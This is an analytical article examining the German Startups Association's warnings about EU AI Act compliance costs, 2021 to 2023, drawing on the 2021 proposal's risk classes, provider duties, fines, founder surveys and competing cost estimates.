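# The German Startup Association's warnings about EU AI Act compliance costs, 2021–2023

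## The Startup-Verband and the European Commission's 2021 proposal

The German Startups Association (Bundesverband Deutsche Startups, or Startup-Verband) is the main lobby group for Germany's startups. Between 2021 and 2023, while the European Union negotiated its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, the association warned that the law would heavily burden young companies. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. How fair the warnings were depends largely on what the proposal would have required of a small company.

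### The association and its neighbours

Eighteen startup entrepreneurs founded the association in September 2012, after a tax plan brought them together. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, wanted to tax dividends from small shareholdings, and the founders feared this would hurt the private investors ("business angels") who fund new companies. The association had more than 500 members by 2015. A short profile by Bundesverband Deutsche Startups (2022) gives 1,200 members, including established corporations and investors as well as startups and larger "scaleups". The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register, gives 1,032 for March 2024. Membership may have fallen, or the two counts may follow different rules.

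The association had a small lobbying operation in 2023, with the equivalent of 1.45 full-time lobbyists and at most €150,000 in lobbying spending, according to its register entry. Christian Miele chaired the association until 5 December 2023, when Verena Pausder took over, according to its annual accounts, the *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023*.

For its yearly survey of the sector, the association has defined a startup as a company less than ten years old that has an innovative technology or business model and is growing fast or aims to. A company that fits this definition can have five employees or 500. EU law classifies companies by size, and most of the relief in the proposal depended on that classification.

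Three other organisations spoke for some of the same companies. The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) lobbies for AI companies and has worked with the Startup-Verband on studies. Bitkom represents Germany's digital industry, including big corporations. Allied for Startups is a Brussels umbrella group of startup associations, and the Startup-Verband's register entry lists it among the association's memberships in 2024. Complaints about the AI Act from all these groups can sound alike, but the Startup-Verband did not issue the other three's statements.

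### What counted as high-risk

The European Commission published its draft law, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on 21 April 2021. It covered software that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for goals that people set, if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The list ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistical methods. This made the definition broad, although most respondents to the Commission's 2020 consultation had asked for a narrow one.

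A ten-person company might sell employers software that ranks job applicants by suitability. The product would count as an AI system even if it used a simple statistical formula to rank them.

What the company then had to do depended on the risk. A summary page that the European Commission (2021) put online under the same title sorts uses of AI into four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The proposal banned a few practices outright, such as "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places.
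- **High risk.** The seller could market the system, but only under strict duties.
- **Limited risk.** People had to learn that they were talking to a chatbot, for instance, or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else stayed free of new duties, though the Commission wanted companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

A system could become high-risk by either of two routes. The first covered machines, toys, medical devices and other products, but only where EU product safety law already required an outside body to check them before sale. An AI system was high-risk if it was such a product or served as a safety component of one. The AI requirements would apply to cars and aircraft only through later changes to their own safety laws.

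The other route was Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. The employment entry covers recruitment software, including tools that screen or filter applications, so the ranking product is high-risk. *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (Regulating for Globalization, 2021), a labour-law commentary that quotes the entry, called the high-risk label appropriate for AI at work. Unlike the startups, it criticised the proposal for doing too little, and found the protection for workers far from sufficient.

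Classification depended on the software's purpose, not its technical sophistication or the seller's size. The same ranking method would be classed as minimal risk if it sorted films for a streaming service. Software for a listed use was automatically classed as high-risk, even if the company could show that its own product did little harm. The Commission could also add uses within the eight areas if they posed at least as much risk as those already listed.

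### The provider's duties

Most of the duties fell on the "provider". *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, in order to put it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The ten-person company would therefore be the provider even if a contractor wrote the code, and so would an American competitor selling to German employers. The employers would be "users", with lighter duties such as following the instructions and monitoring the system's performance. An employer who substantially modified the software would become the provider in the company's place.

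The company would first have to set up a risk management process and keep it running for as long as the product was in use. It would have to identify foreseeable risks, such as the software ranking older applicants lower for no good reason, and consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. It would then have to reduce those risks, test the software before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and tell customers what risk remained.

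The data rules covered the records the company used to train and test its software. These had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and they had to suit the people and places the product was meant for. The company also had to check the data for bias, which would take substantial effort because past hiring decisions, an obvious source of training data, reflect the preferences of whoever made them. It could process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this check under safeguards. No large collection of real CVs is free of errors, so the company could not meet the standard if it was read literally.

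Technical documentation had to exist before the first sale and stay up to date, so that an authority could judge from it whether the system met the requirements. The software also had to log its own operation automatically and come with instructions stating its purpose, tested accuracy and known limits.

**Human oversight** had to be partly built into the product. A recruiter had to be able to understand its capabilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output, and disregard or reverse a ranking. A bare list of names and scores would probably not have been enough. The company also had to make the system suitably accurate and protect it against tampering.

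Finally, the company needed a **quality management system**, meaning written procedures for keeping its design, testing, data and monitoring in line with the law. The proposal listed thirteen matters for these procedures to cover, including a compliance strategy, data handling, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. A provider could scale the system to the size of its organisation but had to cover all thirteen. In a ten-person company, the software developers would often write the procedures themselves.

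The European Commission defended these requirements as already normal practice for many careful companies. It pointed out that they derived from its expert group's ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had helped to pilot. This is better support for the substance of the rules than for the amount of work they require, because the pilot concerned a self-assessment checklist, which takes much less work than running a quality management system under threat of a fine.

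### Who checks the system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider had to put it through a conformity assessment to check that it met the Act's requirements. Under "internal control", the provider examined its own quality management system, documentation and design. Otherwise, a "notified body", an independent testing organisation that a member state had approved for the task, examined the quality management system and the documentation.

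| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | As the safety law for that product prescribes, generally with a notified body |
| Biometric identification, where the provider has fully applied official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric identification, where such standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
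| The other seven areas of Annex III, including recruitment | The provider itself |

The ranking company could thus assess itself. Business had asked for roughly this. In the consultation, more than half of those who commented on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment before sale combined with official controls afterwards. The Commission kept the power to later require outside assessment for the other Annex III uses. The adopted law kept the basic division, but according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended the article.

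The proposal relied on "harmonised standards", which are detailed technical norms. A provider that followed them could presume that it had met the law. In 2021 the European standards bodies had not yet written these standards for the AI Act. Without them, the ten-person company assessing its own system would have to decide what "representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy meant for a ranking of applicants, and would be responsible for that decision.

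Once the product passed, the company would sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and enter the system in a public EU database. It would have to keep the paperwork for ten years. Any substantial modification would require a new assessment, which matters to a startup that rebuilds its product every few months. For software that keeps learning after sale, changes the company had planned and documented at the first assessment would not count as substantial.

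The company also had to keep collecting data on how the software performed with customers. If it learned of a serious incident, or of a malfunction that breached EU rules protecting fundamental rights, it had to report it within 15 days. A ranking that unlawfully discriminated against women could count as such a breach. Inspectors could demand the training data and, where necessary, the source code.

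### Relief for small firms, and the fines

The best-known concession was the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The German version, the European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), uses the word *Reallabor*, and German politicians later debated sandboxes under that name. Startups and small providers would have priority for places, but the proposal did not oblige any country to open a sandbox, and participants remained liable for harm to third parties. Participants could reuse personal data collected for other purposes only for projects in the public interest, in fields such as public health, crime prevention and the environment, so the ranking company could not have used this permission.

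The proposal also required member states to run information campaigns for small firms and, where appropriate, set up a channel for their questions. Fees for conformity assessment had to be reduced in proportion to a small provider's size and market. The reduction would have helped a young medical-device maker that needed a notified body, but not the ranking company, which would assess itself and pay no such fee.

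In the proposal, "small-scale provider" meant a micro or small enterprise, which in EU usage has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The rules on sandboxes and fines also mentioned startups, without defining the term, but the rule on fees did not. A startup with 80 employees would therefore have paid the full fees.

The maximum fines came in three bands, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher:

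| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, or the data rules for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% |
| Any other duty | €20 million or 4% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €10 million or 2% |

In every band, the percentage of turnover exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover passes €500 million, so the fixed sum was the maximum fine for any startup. If the ranking company took in €1 million a year, it could be fined up to €30 million for poor training data, which is thirty times its revenue and the same maximum as for social scoring. Authorities were unlikely to go that far. The proposal required member states to consider the economic viability of small providers and startups when setting penalties, and each fine had to reflect the gravity of the breach and the size of the company. But the draft set no lower maximum for small firms,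 and a founder or investor reading it in 2021 would have seen the full amount.

### From proposal to law

The proposal went to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text on 29 November 2021 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and their negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The final decision, Regulation 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 (EU Monitor, *COM(2021)206*, 2021). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

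## What the association argued and what founders told it

### The record for 2021–2023

The Startup-Verband's clearest criticism of the AI Act dates from 2024, after negotiators had settled the text. Web searches found no press release, consultation response or quotation from 2021–2023 in which the association itself attacked the proposal, but they did not cover its news archive or the Commission's feedback portal, so one may exist. In December 2021 the association published a study that reported founders' worries about the planned rules. The sharper protests from those years came from related groups.

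The association seems to have had other priorities at the time. In their foreword to the *Deutscher Startup Monitor 2021* (2021), the association's yearly survey of the sector, Christian Miele and Gesa Miczaika named talent, capital and fair competition. The European AI Forum submitted its *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that August on behalf of seven national AI associations, including the KI Bundesverband but not the Startup-Verband. The Startup-Verband did comment on other laws. Its *Stellungnahme Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2023), dated 19 September, deals with a planned German law on employee data.

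In May 2024 the association sent the Bundestag a written statement on the AI Act. It welcomed a common European framework but said that smaller firms bore a disproportionate burden. The statement came five months after the political deal, so it is weak evidence of what the association argued while the text was still being negotiated. The Lobbyregister's *Harmonisierte und praxisorientierte Umsetzung des EU AI Act auf nationaler Ebene etablieren* (2024), which the association first entered on 7 June, describes its aim as a lean implementation of the Act in Germany, harmonised across Europe. The association may have started lobbying on the Act well before then.

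### The argument in four premises

The case that startup and AI lobbies made against the proposal comes down to four premises:

1. Many startups would find their products classed as high-risk.
2. The duties cost a largely fixed sum, which weighs more on a small firm than on a large one.
3. Unclear rules add further cost and delay.
4. The relief offered to small firms is too small to make up for this.

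The Startup-Verband itself stated the premise about small firms' burden in May 2024, and its 2021 study reported that legal uncertainty was a problem for founders. Its allies made the 2021–2023 statements about the other two premises.

On 14 June 2023, the day the European Parliament agreed its position, KI Bundesverband chair Jörg Bienert objected to a "pauschal" (blanket) high-risk classification, which he said would drive innovation and know-how out of Europe (KI Bundesverband, 2023). The Startup-Verband was more guarded. In *Startups und generative KI*, a study the association published, Hirschfeld, Gilde and colleagues (2024) noted the common criticism that the Act targets the technology's general risks when it should regulate specific applications, but said they did not want to enter this "past" debate.

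That criticism fits the rules lawmakers added during the negotiations for general-purpose models, such as large language models, better than it fits the high-risk rules, because Annex III lists specific applications. The study also closed by recommending that lawmakers concentrate on competition problems and high-risk fields, so the association accepted in 2024 that some uses needed regulation. The remaining question was how many startups the high-risk category would cover.

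Fixed compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. If the documentation, data checks and written procedures for one product take an employee a full year, they use a tenth of that year's working time at the ten-person company that sells applicant-ranking software. At a corporation with 1,000 staff, they use a thousandth. The real difference would be smaller, because the duties apply to each high-risk system and a corporation may sell twenty. But unlike a startup with a single product, the corporation can reuse its procedures and lawyers from one product to the next.

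The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) made a related complaint in July 2023, when its paper *Towards the finish line* warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for the whole European AI sector and a "dangerous competitive disadvantage". The paper compared Europe with its rivals, while the Startup-Verband's May 2024 statement compared small firms with large ones. The comparison with rivals is the weaker of the two within the European market, because an American provider would face the same duties there. It is stronger for companies that grow at home first, because an American startup could reach a considerable size before it had to deal with the Act.

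**Legal uncertainty.** A company whose software drafts job advertisements might not know whether its product counts as recruitment software under Annex III. It could pay a lawyer for an opinion, prepare documentation it might not need, or delay the launch. Each option costs money, and a customer or investor may hold back until the company can give a clear answer. The ranking company would face similar choices while the technical standards were missing.

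The AI associations in the European AI Forum told the Commission that the proposal lacked clear definitions and that its definition of AI was too broad, covering almost any software. The criticism of its breadth was reasonable, but a broad definition is not necessarily unclear, and most software that met it would have been classed as minimal-risk.

The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) objected mostly to how the AI Act was drafted, and it also saw legal uncertainty as a reason to have a law. In a position paper of March 2021, a month before the Act was proposed, it wrote that AI developers already faced great legal uncertainty and lacked the clear framework they needed to succeed and raise money, so it supported the EU's plan to adapt the rules. The German AI Association's *EU AI Act* (2023), a press statement of 10 December, welcomed the final deal as a step towards legal certainty.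 When the German government's approval came into doubt the following month, the KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that companies could face months of uncertainty if the law failed.

The Startup-Verband later made a similar argument in its comment on the German implementing law, *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025). It warned that different authorities might reach different conclusions and impose contradictory requirements on companies. It asked the authorities to publish common, binding interpretations. It argued that founders needed predictable procedures to win investors and customers and to enter the market.

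The day after the Commission published its proposal, Allied for Startups' *Designing Artificial Intelligence requirements that consider startups will allow for innovation* (2021) welcomed the regulatory sandboxes and the measures for small firms but warned of complexity. The Startup-Verband's own comment on sandboxes came in October 2025, when it called for the authority to carry out binding conformity checks inside them, so that companies could rely on the result when selling their products.

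### What AI startups said in December 2021

*Startups and Artificial Intelligence* appeared in December 2021, eight months after the proposal. The Startup-Verband produced the study with support from hubraum, Deutsche Telekom's startup incubator, and presented it with the KI Bundesverband. It combined a survey of German startups with a comparison of investment across countries. AI clearly affected the business models of 43% of the startups, and the questions about ethics and regulation concerned this AI sector.

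According to the KI Bundesverband's summary, 47% viewed European regulation positively, as a way to establish trust and as a European selling point. A hospital or employer cannot easily inspect the software it buys and may hesitate to rely on a two-year-old company, but a CE mark on the product gives it some reason to trust an unfamiliar seller.

The same summary calls legal uncertainty and practical feasibility "major challenges", and Verena Fulde, who announced the results for Deutsche Telekom, wrote that both needed more attention. Neither source gives a percentage for these worries, so it is impossible to tell whether more founders feared the rules than hoped to gain from them. Both also omit the number of AI startups that answered. Some of the remaining 53% may have been neutral or undecided rather than opposed. The KI Bundesverband headed the result "Divided views on regulation", which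 is a fair description.

Most of the AI startups surveyed did not object to ethical limits in principle. 81% said that developers must consider ethical questions, and 88% wanted to take on social responsibility. Giving these answers did not require a company to spend anything, so they are weak evidence of its willingness to pay for documentation and testing.

In her comment for the announcement, the association's managing director, Franziska Teubert, spoke about bringing AI into practice, capital and the shortage of women founders, but did not mention regulation. Women made up 12% of founders in the AI sector. The study had found that investors put ten times as much money per head into AI startups in the United States as in Germany, and 19 times as much in Israel. Another demand, better access to company data, had the support of 64% of the AI startups.

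### The survey of early 2024

Hirschfeld and colleagues surveyed 306 German startups in January and February 2024, again with support from hubraum. ChatGPT had by then shifted attention to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and the survey concentrated on it. They classed about 19% of the companies, or roughly 58, as having a "GenAI focus" because these companies said both that generative AI had a very large influence on their business model and that it was part of their product. The group includes companies that train their own models and companies that build on someone else's.

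Of the 58 companies in this group, 61% (about 35) expected the AI Act to bring more bureaucracy to their own business, and 47% (about 27) expected to lose speed and the ability to innovate. Even if the sample were random, its size means the true shares could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower.

All of these answers were forecasts, because no company had yet had to comply with the Act. The European Parliament did not approve the final text until March 2024. Only 23% of the GenAI-focused startups had a product on the market, while 58% were still doing research and development or testing whether their idea worked. The 61% figure also does not show how much bureaucracy the founders expected, which could have been a few forms or a new full-time post.

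Only half of the group said they knew the contents of the Act well. The other half's answers are poor evidence of what compliance would involve, though their concerns are not baseless, because a founder who cannot tell what a law requires has a real problem. Hirschfeld and colleagues concluded that politicians should explain the rules better and involve young companies that cannot yet be active in Brussels. In a comment printed in the study, Daniel Abbou, managing director of the KI Bundesverband, described "enormous uncertainty" among founders about the practical effects and asked for early signals on who would set the rules and how much work they would create.

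More than half of the GenAI-focused startups named the pace of technological competition as a problem, and more than half named access to computing infrastructure and its cost. Uncertainty over the AI Act ranked behind both, but ahead of winning customers' trust (37%) and finding qualified staff (33%).

The study's investment figures are consistent with this. Between 2020 and 2023, investors put about €7 per head into generative AI startups in Germany and €83 in the United States. For startups of all kinds, the American lead was about six to one, half as large as for generative AI. The study considered whether investors were wary of European regulation but had no data to answer this. The gap opened before any company had to follow the Act, so compliance costs cannot have caused it, although expectations of future rules might have contributed.

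Founders kept starting AI companies while the EU negotiated the AI Act. The number of new AI-related startups in Germany rose from 204 in 2022 to 341 in 2023, a 67% increase in a year when startup formation fell overall. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that the pending law had put founders off AI altogether, though the boom that followed ChatGPT may have outweighed any deterrent effect.

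At least one founder in the study saw a commercial advantage in strict rules. Marian Gläser, who runs the startup brighter AI, described ethics and data protection as a selling point worldwide, beyond what the EU required.

### Testing the headline figures

The study lists among its key findings that the AI Act is an additional obstacle. In support, it reports that 33% of GenAI-focused startups saw the Act as a clear obstacle to innovation and 29% as a clear competitive disadvantage, while "only" 7% stressed a gain in trust and 8% legal certainty. By these figures, critics outnumber supporters by more than four to one.

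The figures count only the founders who fully agreed with each statement. A chart later in the study also shows those who simply agreed, and adding them gives approximately these totals:

| Statement about the AI Act | GenAI focus: fully agree | GenAI focus: agree | GenAI focus: total | Other startups: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It hampers innovation in Europe | 33% | 28% | 61% | 58% |
| It is a competitive disadvantage | 29% | 25% | 54% | 48% |
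| It creates legal certainty | 8% | 41% | 49% | 44% |
| It creates trust in society | 7% | 41% | 48% | 42% |

The critical view is still more common. About 35 companies (61%) expected the Act to slow innovation, while about 28 (48%) expected it to increase customer trust. Almost half of the group saw each of the benefits that are played down in the key findings. The shares for innovation and trust add up to 109%, so at least 9% of the group expected both effects.

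The headline does reflect a difference in how strongly founders felt. More than half of those who saw an obstacle to innovation felt strongly about it, compared with about one in seven of those who saw a gain in trust. An association may reasonably report that critics are more convinced than supporters, but a reader who sees only the 33% and the 7% will probably conclude, wrongly, that hardly any founders expected a benefit.

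Hirschfeld and colleagues also wrote that GenAI-focused startups judged the Act more negatively than the rest. Those startups agreed more often with both criticisms, but also with both positive statements. Companies closer to the technology seem to have held stronger opinions in general.

### Why 2021 and 2024 do not form a trend

The share who welcomed regulation in 2021 (47%) is not comparable with either the 7% who saw a gain in trust in 2024 or the full 48% from that year. The first comparison would suggest that support had collapsed, and the second that nothing had changed.

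The 2021 figure concerns AI startups in general and a draft that was a few months old. It combines trust and a European selling point in one result, whereas the 2024 survey asked about trust in society and legal certainty separately and did not offer the selling point as an option. The law had changed in between, most of all for generative AI. The companies had changed too, since 40% of the GenAI-focused startups dated from 2023 or later and could not have answered the earlier survey.

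### Bitkom's survey of tech startups

A second survey from the same months had milder results. *Kaum ein Startup kommt noch ohne Künstliche Intelligenz aus* (2024) reports on an online survey of 172 German tech startups that the research arm of Bitkom, the digital industry association, conducted between mid-February and mid-April. Bitkom describes the survey as not representative. Of the startups, 33% saw the AI Act as a competitive disadvantage for their own company against firms from countries such as the United States or China, and 25% expected it to restrict their use or development of AI.

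Bitkom's 33% matches the Startup-Verband's headline figure only by coincidence, since the latter is the share of GenAI-focused startups that fully agreed that the Act hampers innovation in Europe. The closer comparison is with the Startup-Verband's totals for competitive disadvantage, 54% for GenAI-focused startups and 48% for the others. Bitkom's result is well below both, perhaps partly because Bitkom asked founders about their own company.

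In Bitkom's survey, 25% of founders expected the Act to restrict their own startup, while 56% said companies do not develop products like ChatGPT in the EU because of excessive regulation. Founders know their own products better than they know the reasons for Europe's position in AI, so the 25% figure is probably the better guide to the burden they expected.

Only 9% of the startups named legal hurdles and unclear rules in general as an obstacle to using AI, compared with 23% each for lack of money and lack of staff, and 22% for data protection requirements. A third saw no obstacles. Many of the startups only used AI tools in their daily work, which helps explain why legal uncertainty mattered less to them than to the Startup-Verband's GenAI-focused group.

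Startups reported more concern in Bitkom's *Startups setzen voll auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), which surveyed 152 of them between March and May of that year. 43% saw a competitive disadvantage, and 45% expected restrictions, up from 25%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise in random samples of this size, but neither survey was representative, and the second may have reached different kinds of companies. The share naming legal hurdles and unclear rules tripled to 27%. A change in the question may account for some of this increase, because Bitkom's 2025 report gives the AI Act as an example when it describes this answer and the 2024 report does not.

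## How many startups would be high-risk, and what compliance would cost

In 2021 the European Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This was a guess, because lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. The Commission relied on this figure when it forecast the Act's total cost and when it expected the law not to affect the vast majority of small firms.

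### How founders classed their own products

The first figures from startups appeared on 12 December 2022, six days after the Council agreed its position. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 AI startups in Germany and five other EU countries, along with 15 venture capital firms. Liebl and Klein both worked for appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI. Six national AI organisations, including the KI Bundesverband, contributed to the survey. The Startup-Verband is not listed as a partner.

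Each startup chose a risk class for its flagship product, using the Act's annexes as a guide. Between 33% and 50% of the products were classified as high-risk. The upper figure probably includes uncertain cases, since an interim count in the investors' questionnaire lists another 17% of startups as "potentially" high-risk.

These are founders' readings of a draft that was still changing. About a third of the founders, but only a fifth of those in Germany, had not looked at the Act before the survey. Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they could not tell how well respondents understood the rules, and that the sample covers only part of Europe's AI startups. Founders who feared the Act also had more reason to take part.

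About half of the startups (51%) expected the duties to slow their own development work. In their summary, Liebl and Klein describe this as slower AI innovation in Europe, a broader claim than the founders made. The questionnaire also had a faulty "neutral" option, which read that the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits, so a founder who expected the two to balance had no suitable answer.

The summary, which the KI Bundesverband also published on its website, gives 16% as the share of startups that considered giving up AI or leaving the EU. The detailed results give around 12% for that share, and 16% for the share that expected the Act to help them. Someone may have confused the two figures, or the percentages may have different bases. The 113 startups could choose several options and gave 142 answers, so 17 answers would be 12% of all answers but 15% of the startups. Either way, a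 large majority were not considering either step.

Ten or eleven of the investment firms (73%) expected European AI startups to become less competitive. That is too few firms to draw many conclusions about European venture capital.

### A count from outside

*Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a larger study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, followed in 2026, after the Act had become law. Researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German AI startups. They combined votes from five language models to assign each use a risk class, and two human reviewers checked the results. Each startup then received the class of its riskiest use. Till Klein worked on both this study and the survey, so the two are not fully independent.

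The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, mostly because the websites left out relevant details. Of the remaining 559, they classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 as having only transparency duties, and 270 as low-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 startups would be 23% if none of the 69 unclear ones were high-risk and 34% if all were, so the top of this range just reaches the bottom of the survey's range.

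The two studies used different samples. The survey covered startups in six countries that chose to respond, while the institute worked from a broad list of German startups. The law also changed between the studies. The choice of product does not explain the gap, because the later study has the lower figure even though it counted each startup's riskiest use, which should produce a higher figure than counting its flagship product.

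A further reason may be that a quick reading of the Act makes too many systems seem high-risk. The five models put 197 of the 559 startups (35%) in the high-risk class, and human reviewers then moved 55 of them to a lower class. Founders filling in a questionnaire may have made the same kind of mistake.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk does not hold for German AI startups, but the institute counted companies rather than applications. The 628 startups had about four applications each. If every high-risk startup had just one high-risk application, 6% of all applications would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, but the study does not report it.

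Companies are the better unit for judging the burden, though, because a startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones still needs the whole compliance apparatus. By the best available count, about one in four German AI startups needs it. These startups are concentrated in fields such as health, transport and human resources, and the ranking company is in human resources.

### The exception in Article 6(3)

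Under the 2021 proposal, software for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk without exception. Parliament and Council softened this during the negotiations. In the final text, which Sedik and Christakis (2024), in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, reproduce with a table of contents, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must fit one of four descriptions:

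- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that converts CVs into a uniform layout could qualify for the exception. The applicant-ranking software could not, because scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling, and the exception never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exception still has to document why its system qualifies.

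The institute did not apply this exception when it arrived at 25%, because the authorities had not yet published guidance on how to interpret it. So the exception does not explain why the institute's figure is below the survey's 33–50%, and applying it could only lower the 25%. The complaint that the high-risk class was too broad was therefore stronger against the 2021 proposal than it is against the law as adopted.

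### What the Commission counted

The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a single high-risk system, compared with an average development cost of €170,000. It added the costs of work on data (€2,763), documentation (€4,390) and information for users (€3,627), then subtracted about a third from the total of nearly €11,000 for work that careful companies do anyway. It left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, reasoning that a competent company tests its product even without a law. It also left out €7,764 for human oversight, which it expected the customer to pay. If an outside body had to examine a product's documentation, that would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

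The numbers came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission had ordered from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance at roughly 17% of investment in an AI system. The two results are consistent, because the five items above add up to about €29,000, which is 17% of €170,000. The higher figure applies to a company that starts out meeting none of the requirements and pays for all of them itself.

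Neither sum includes the cost of the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up could cost a firm as much as €330,000, and warned that this could be a barrier to entry in lightly regulated industries. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended the omission by saying that most companies that make AI systems already have quality management, so including the cost would be "misleading".

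That assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, whose products need outside approval anyway, but not for a small seller of recruitment software. Tina Klüwer of the startup centre K.I.E.Z. wrote in the German AI Association's July 2023 paper that the German AI startups in a joint survey had three employees on average. Few companies of that size are likely to have formal quality management.

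The study also left out legal advice, because nobody could yet say how many hours a company would need. Companies reported rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. At the lowest rate, 28 hours with a lawyer would double the Commission's estimate for a whole system.

### The dispute over €31 billion

The most widely quoted figure of 2021 came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. The center's report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), started from the Commission's material. Mueller, who wrote the report, said in the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or mid-sized company would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. For a business with a turnover of €10 million, that would be about 40% of its profits.

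In September 2021, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* identified two errors behind the €31 billion estimate. Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total. He had also not deducted the cost of work that companies do anyway. Both objections are sound, and correcting the first error alone reduces the estimate to about €3 billion.

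ITIF reports that Mueller had said earlier that month that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems counts as high-risk. He was right, but that does not make his total correct. If a quarter of all spending went to high-risk systems, in line with the later count of German startups, the same method would give about €8 billion, still before any deduction for normal business practice.

CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was less convincing. It suspected that Mueller had added the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A company starting from nothing does have to pay for both, though not necessarily in the same year. The sum is a worst case, and Mueller did write "up to", but he was wrong to call a company that would pay it "typical".

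Both sides had a stake in the dispute. CEPS was defending its own work for the Commission, and Haataja and Bryson called the Center for Data Innovation, whose critique they discussed, a "high-profile US lobbyist". The two researchers, who examined the costs at company level, also criticised the Commission's analysis.

### The sum for a ten-person company

Suppose the ranking company has ten employees, one product and revenue of €1 million a year. The supporting study has no figures for a firm of this size, but it does for one with 50 employees, and Liebl and Klein quoted them in their questionnaire. Together with the estimates from the Commission and CEPS, they give the following picture:

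| Situation | Cost | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's estimate for one system, without quality management | €6,000–7,000 | under 1% |
| Company has a quality management system: upgrade, upkeep and first product | €159,000–202,000 | 16–20% |
| Company has none: set-up and first product | €193,000–330,000 | 19–33% |
| Upkeep in each later year | €71,400 | 7% |

Without an existing system, the company would spend between a fifth and a third of a year's revenue before it could lawfully sell its product. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes a slightly different range from the same study, €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year, but the conclusion is the same.

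An existing system reduces compliance costs by less than CEPS's reply suggests. It saves €34,000 at the lower end of the estimate and €128,000 at the upper end, which still leaves a large bill. But if that bill includes €71,400 for upkeep that the company was already paying, the Act adds roughly €88,000 to €131,000.

All of these amounts may be too high for a company of ten people. Fewer staff need fewer procedures, and the study's estimates include the price of assessment by an outside body, while the ranking company would assess itself. But even at half the estimated cost, starting from nothing would cost the company 10% to 17% of its revenue, plus legal fees.

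A corporation with 1,000 employees, €100 million in revenue and twenty high-risk products would pay €1.65 million if its quality management system cost five times the study's upper figure. That is less than 2% of revenue, or about €83,000 per product. The startup would have to spread up to €330,000 over a single product. So the fixed-cost argument holds for a small company that must build its procedures from scratch and has no other products to share the cost.

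It is much weaker for the other duties. The Commission pointed out that a provider must repeat most of the work on data and documentation for each new application, so a large company saves little by selling many. If the ranking company already had adequate procedures and the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 were right, the Act would be only a nuisance to it.

Founders' own forecasts add little evidence about compliance costs, because the survey question showed them the official ranges first and many may have repeated those. Of the 63 startups that answered, half named a sum between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. One French startup said it could not estimate the cost: "Not estimable. We are 4 and do not have a quality referent."

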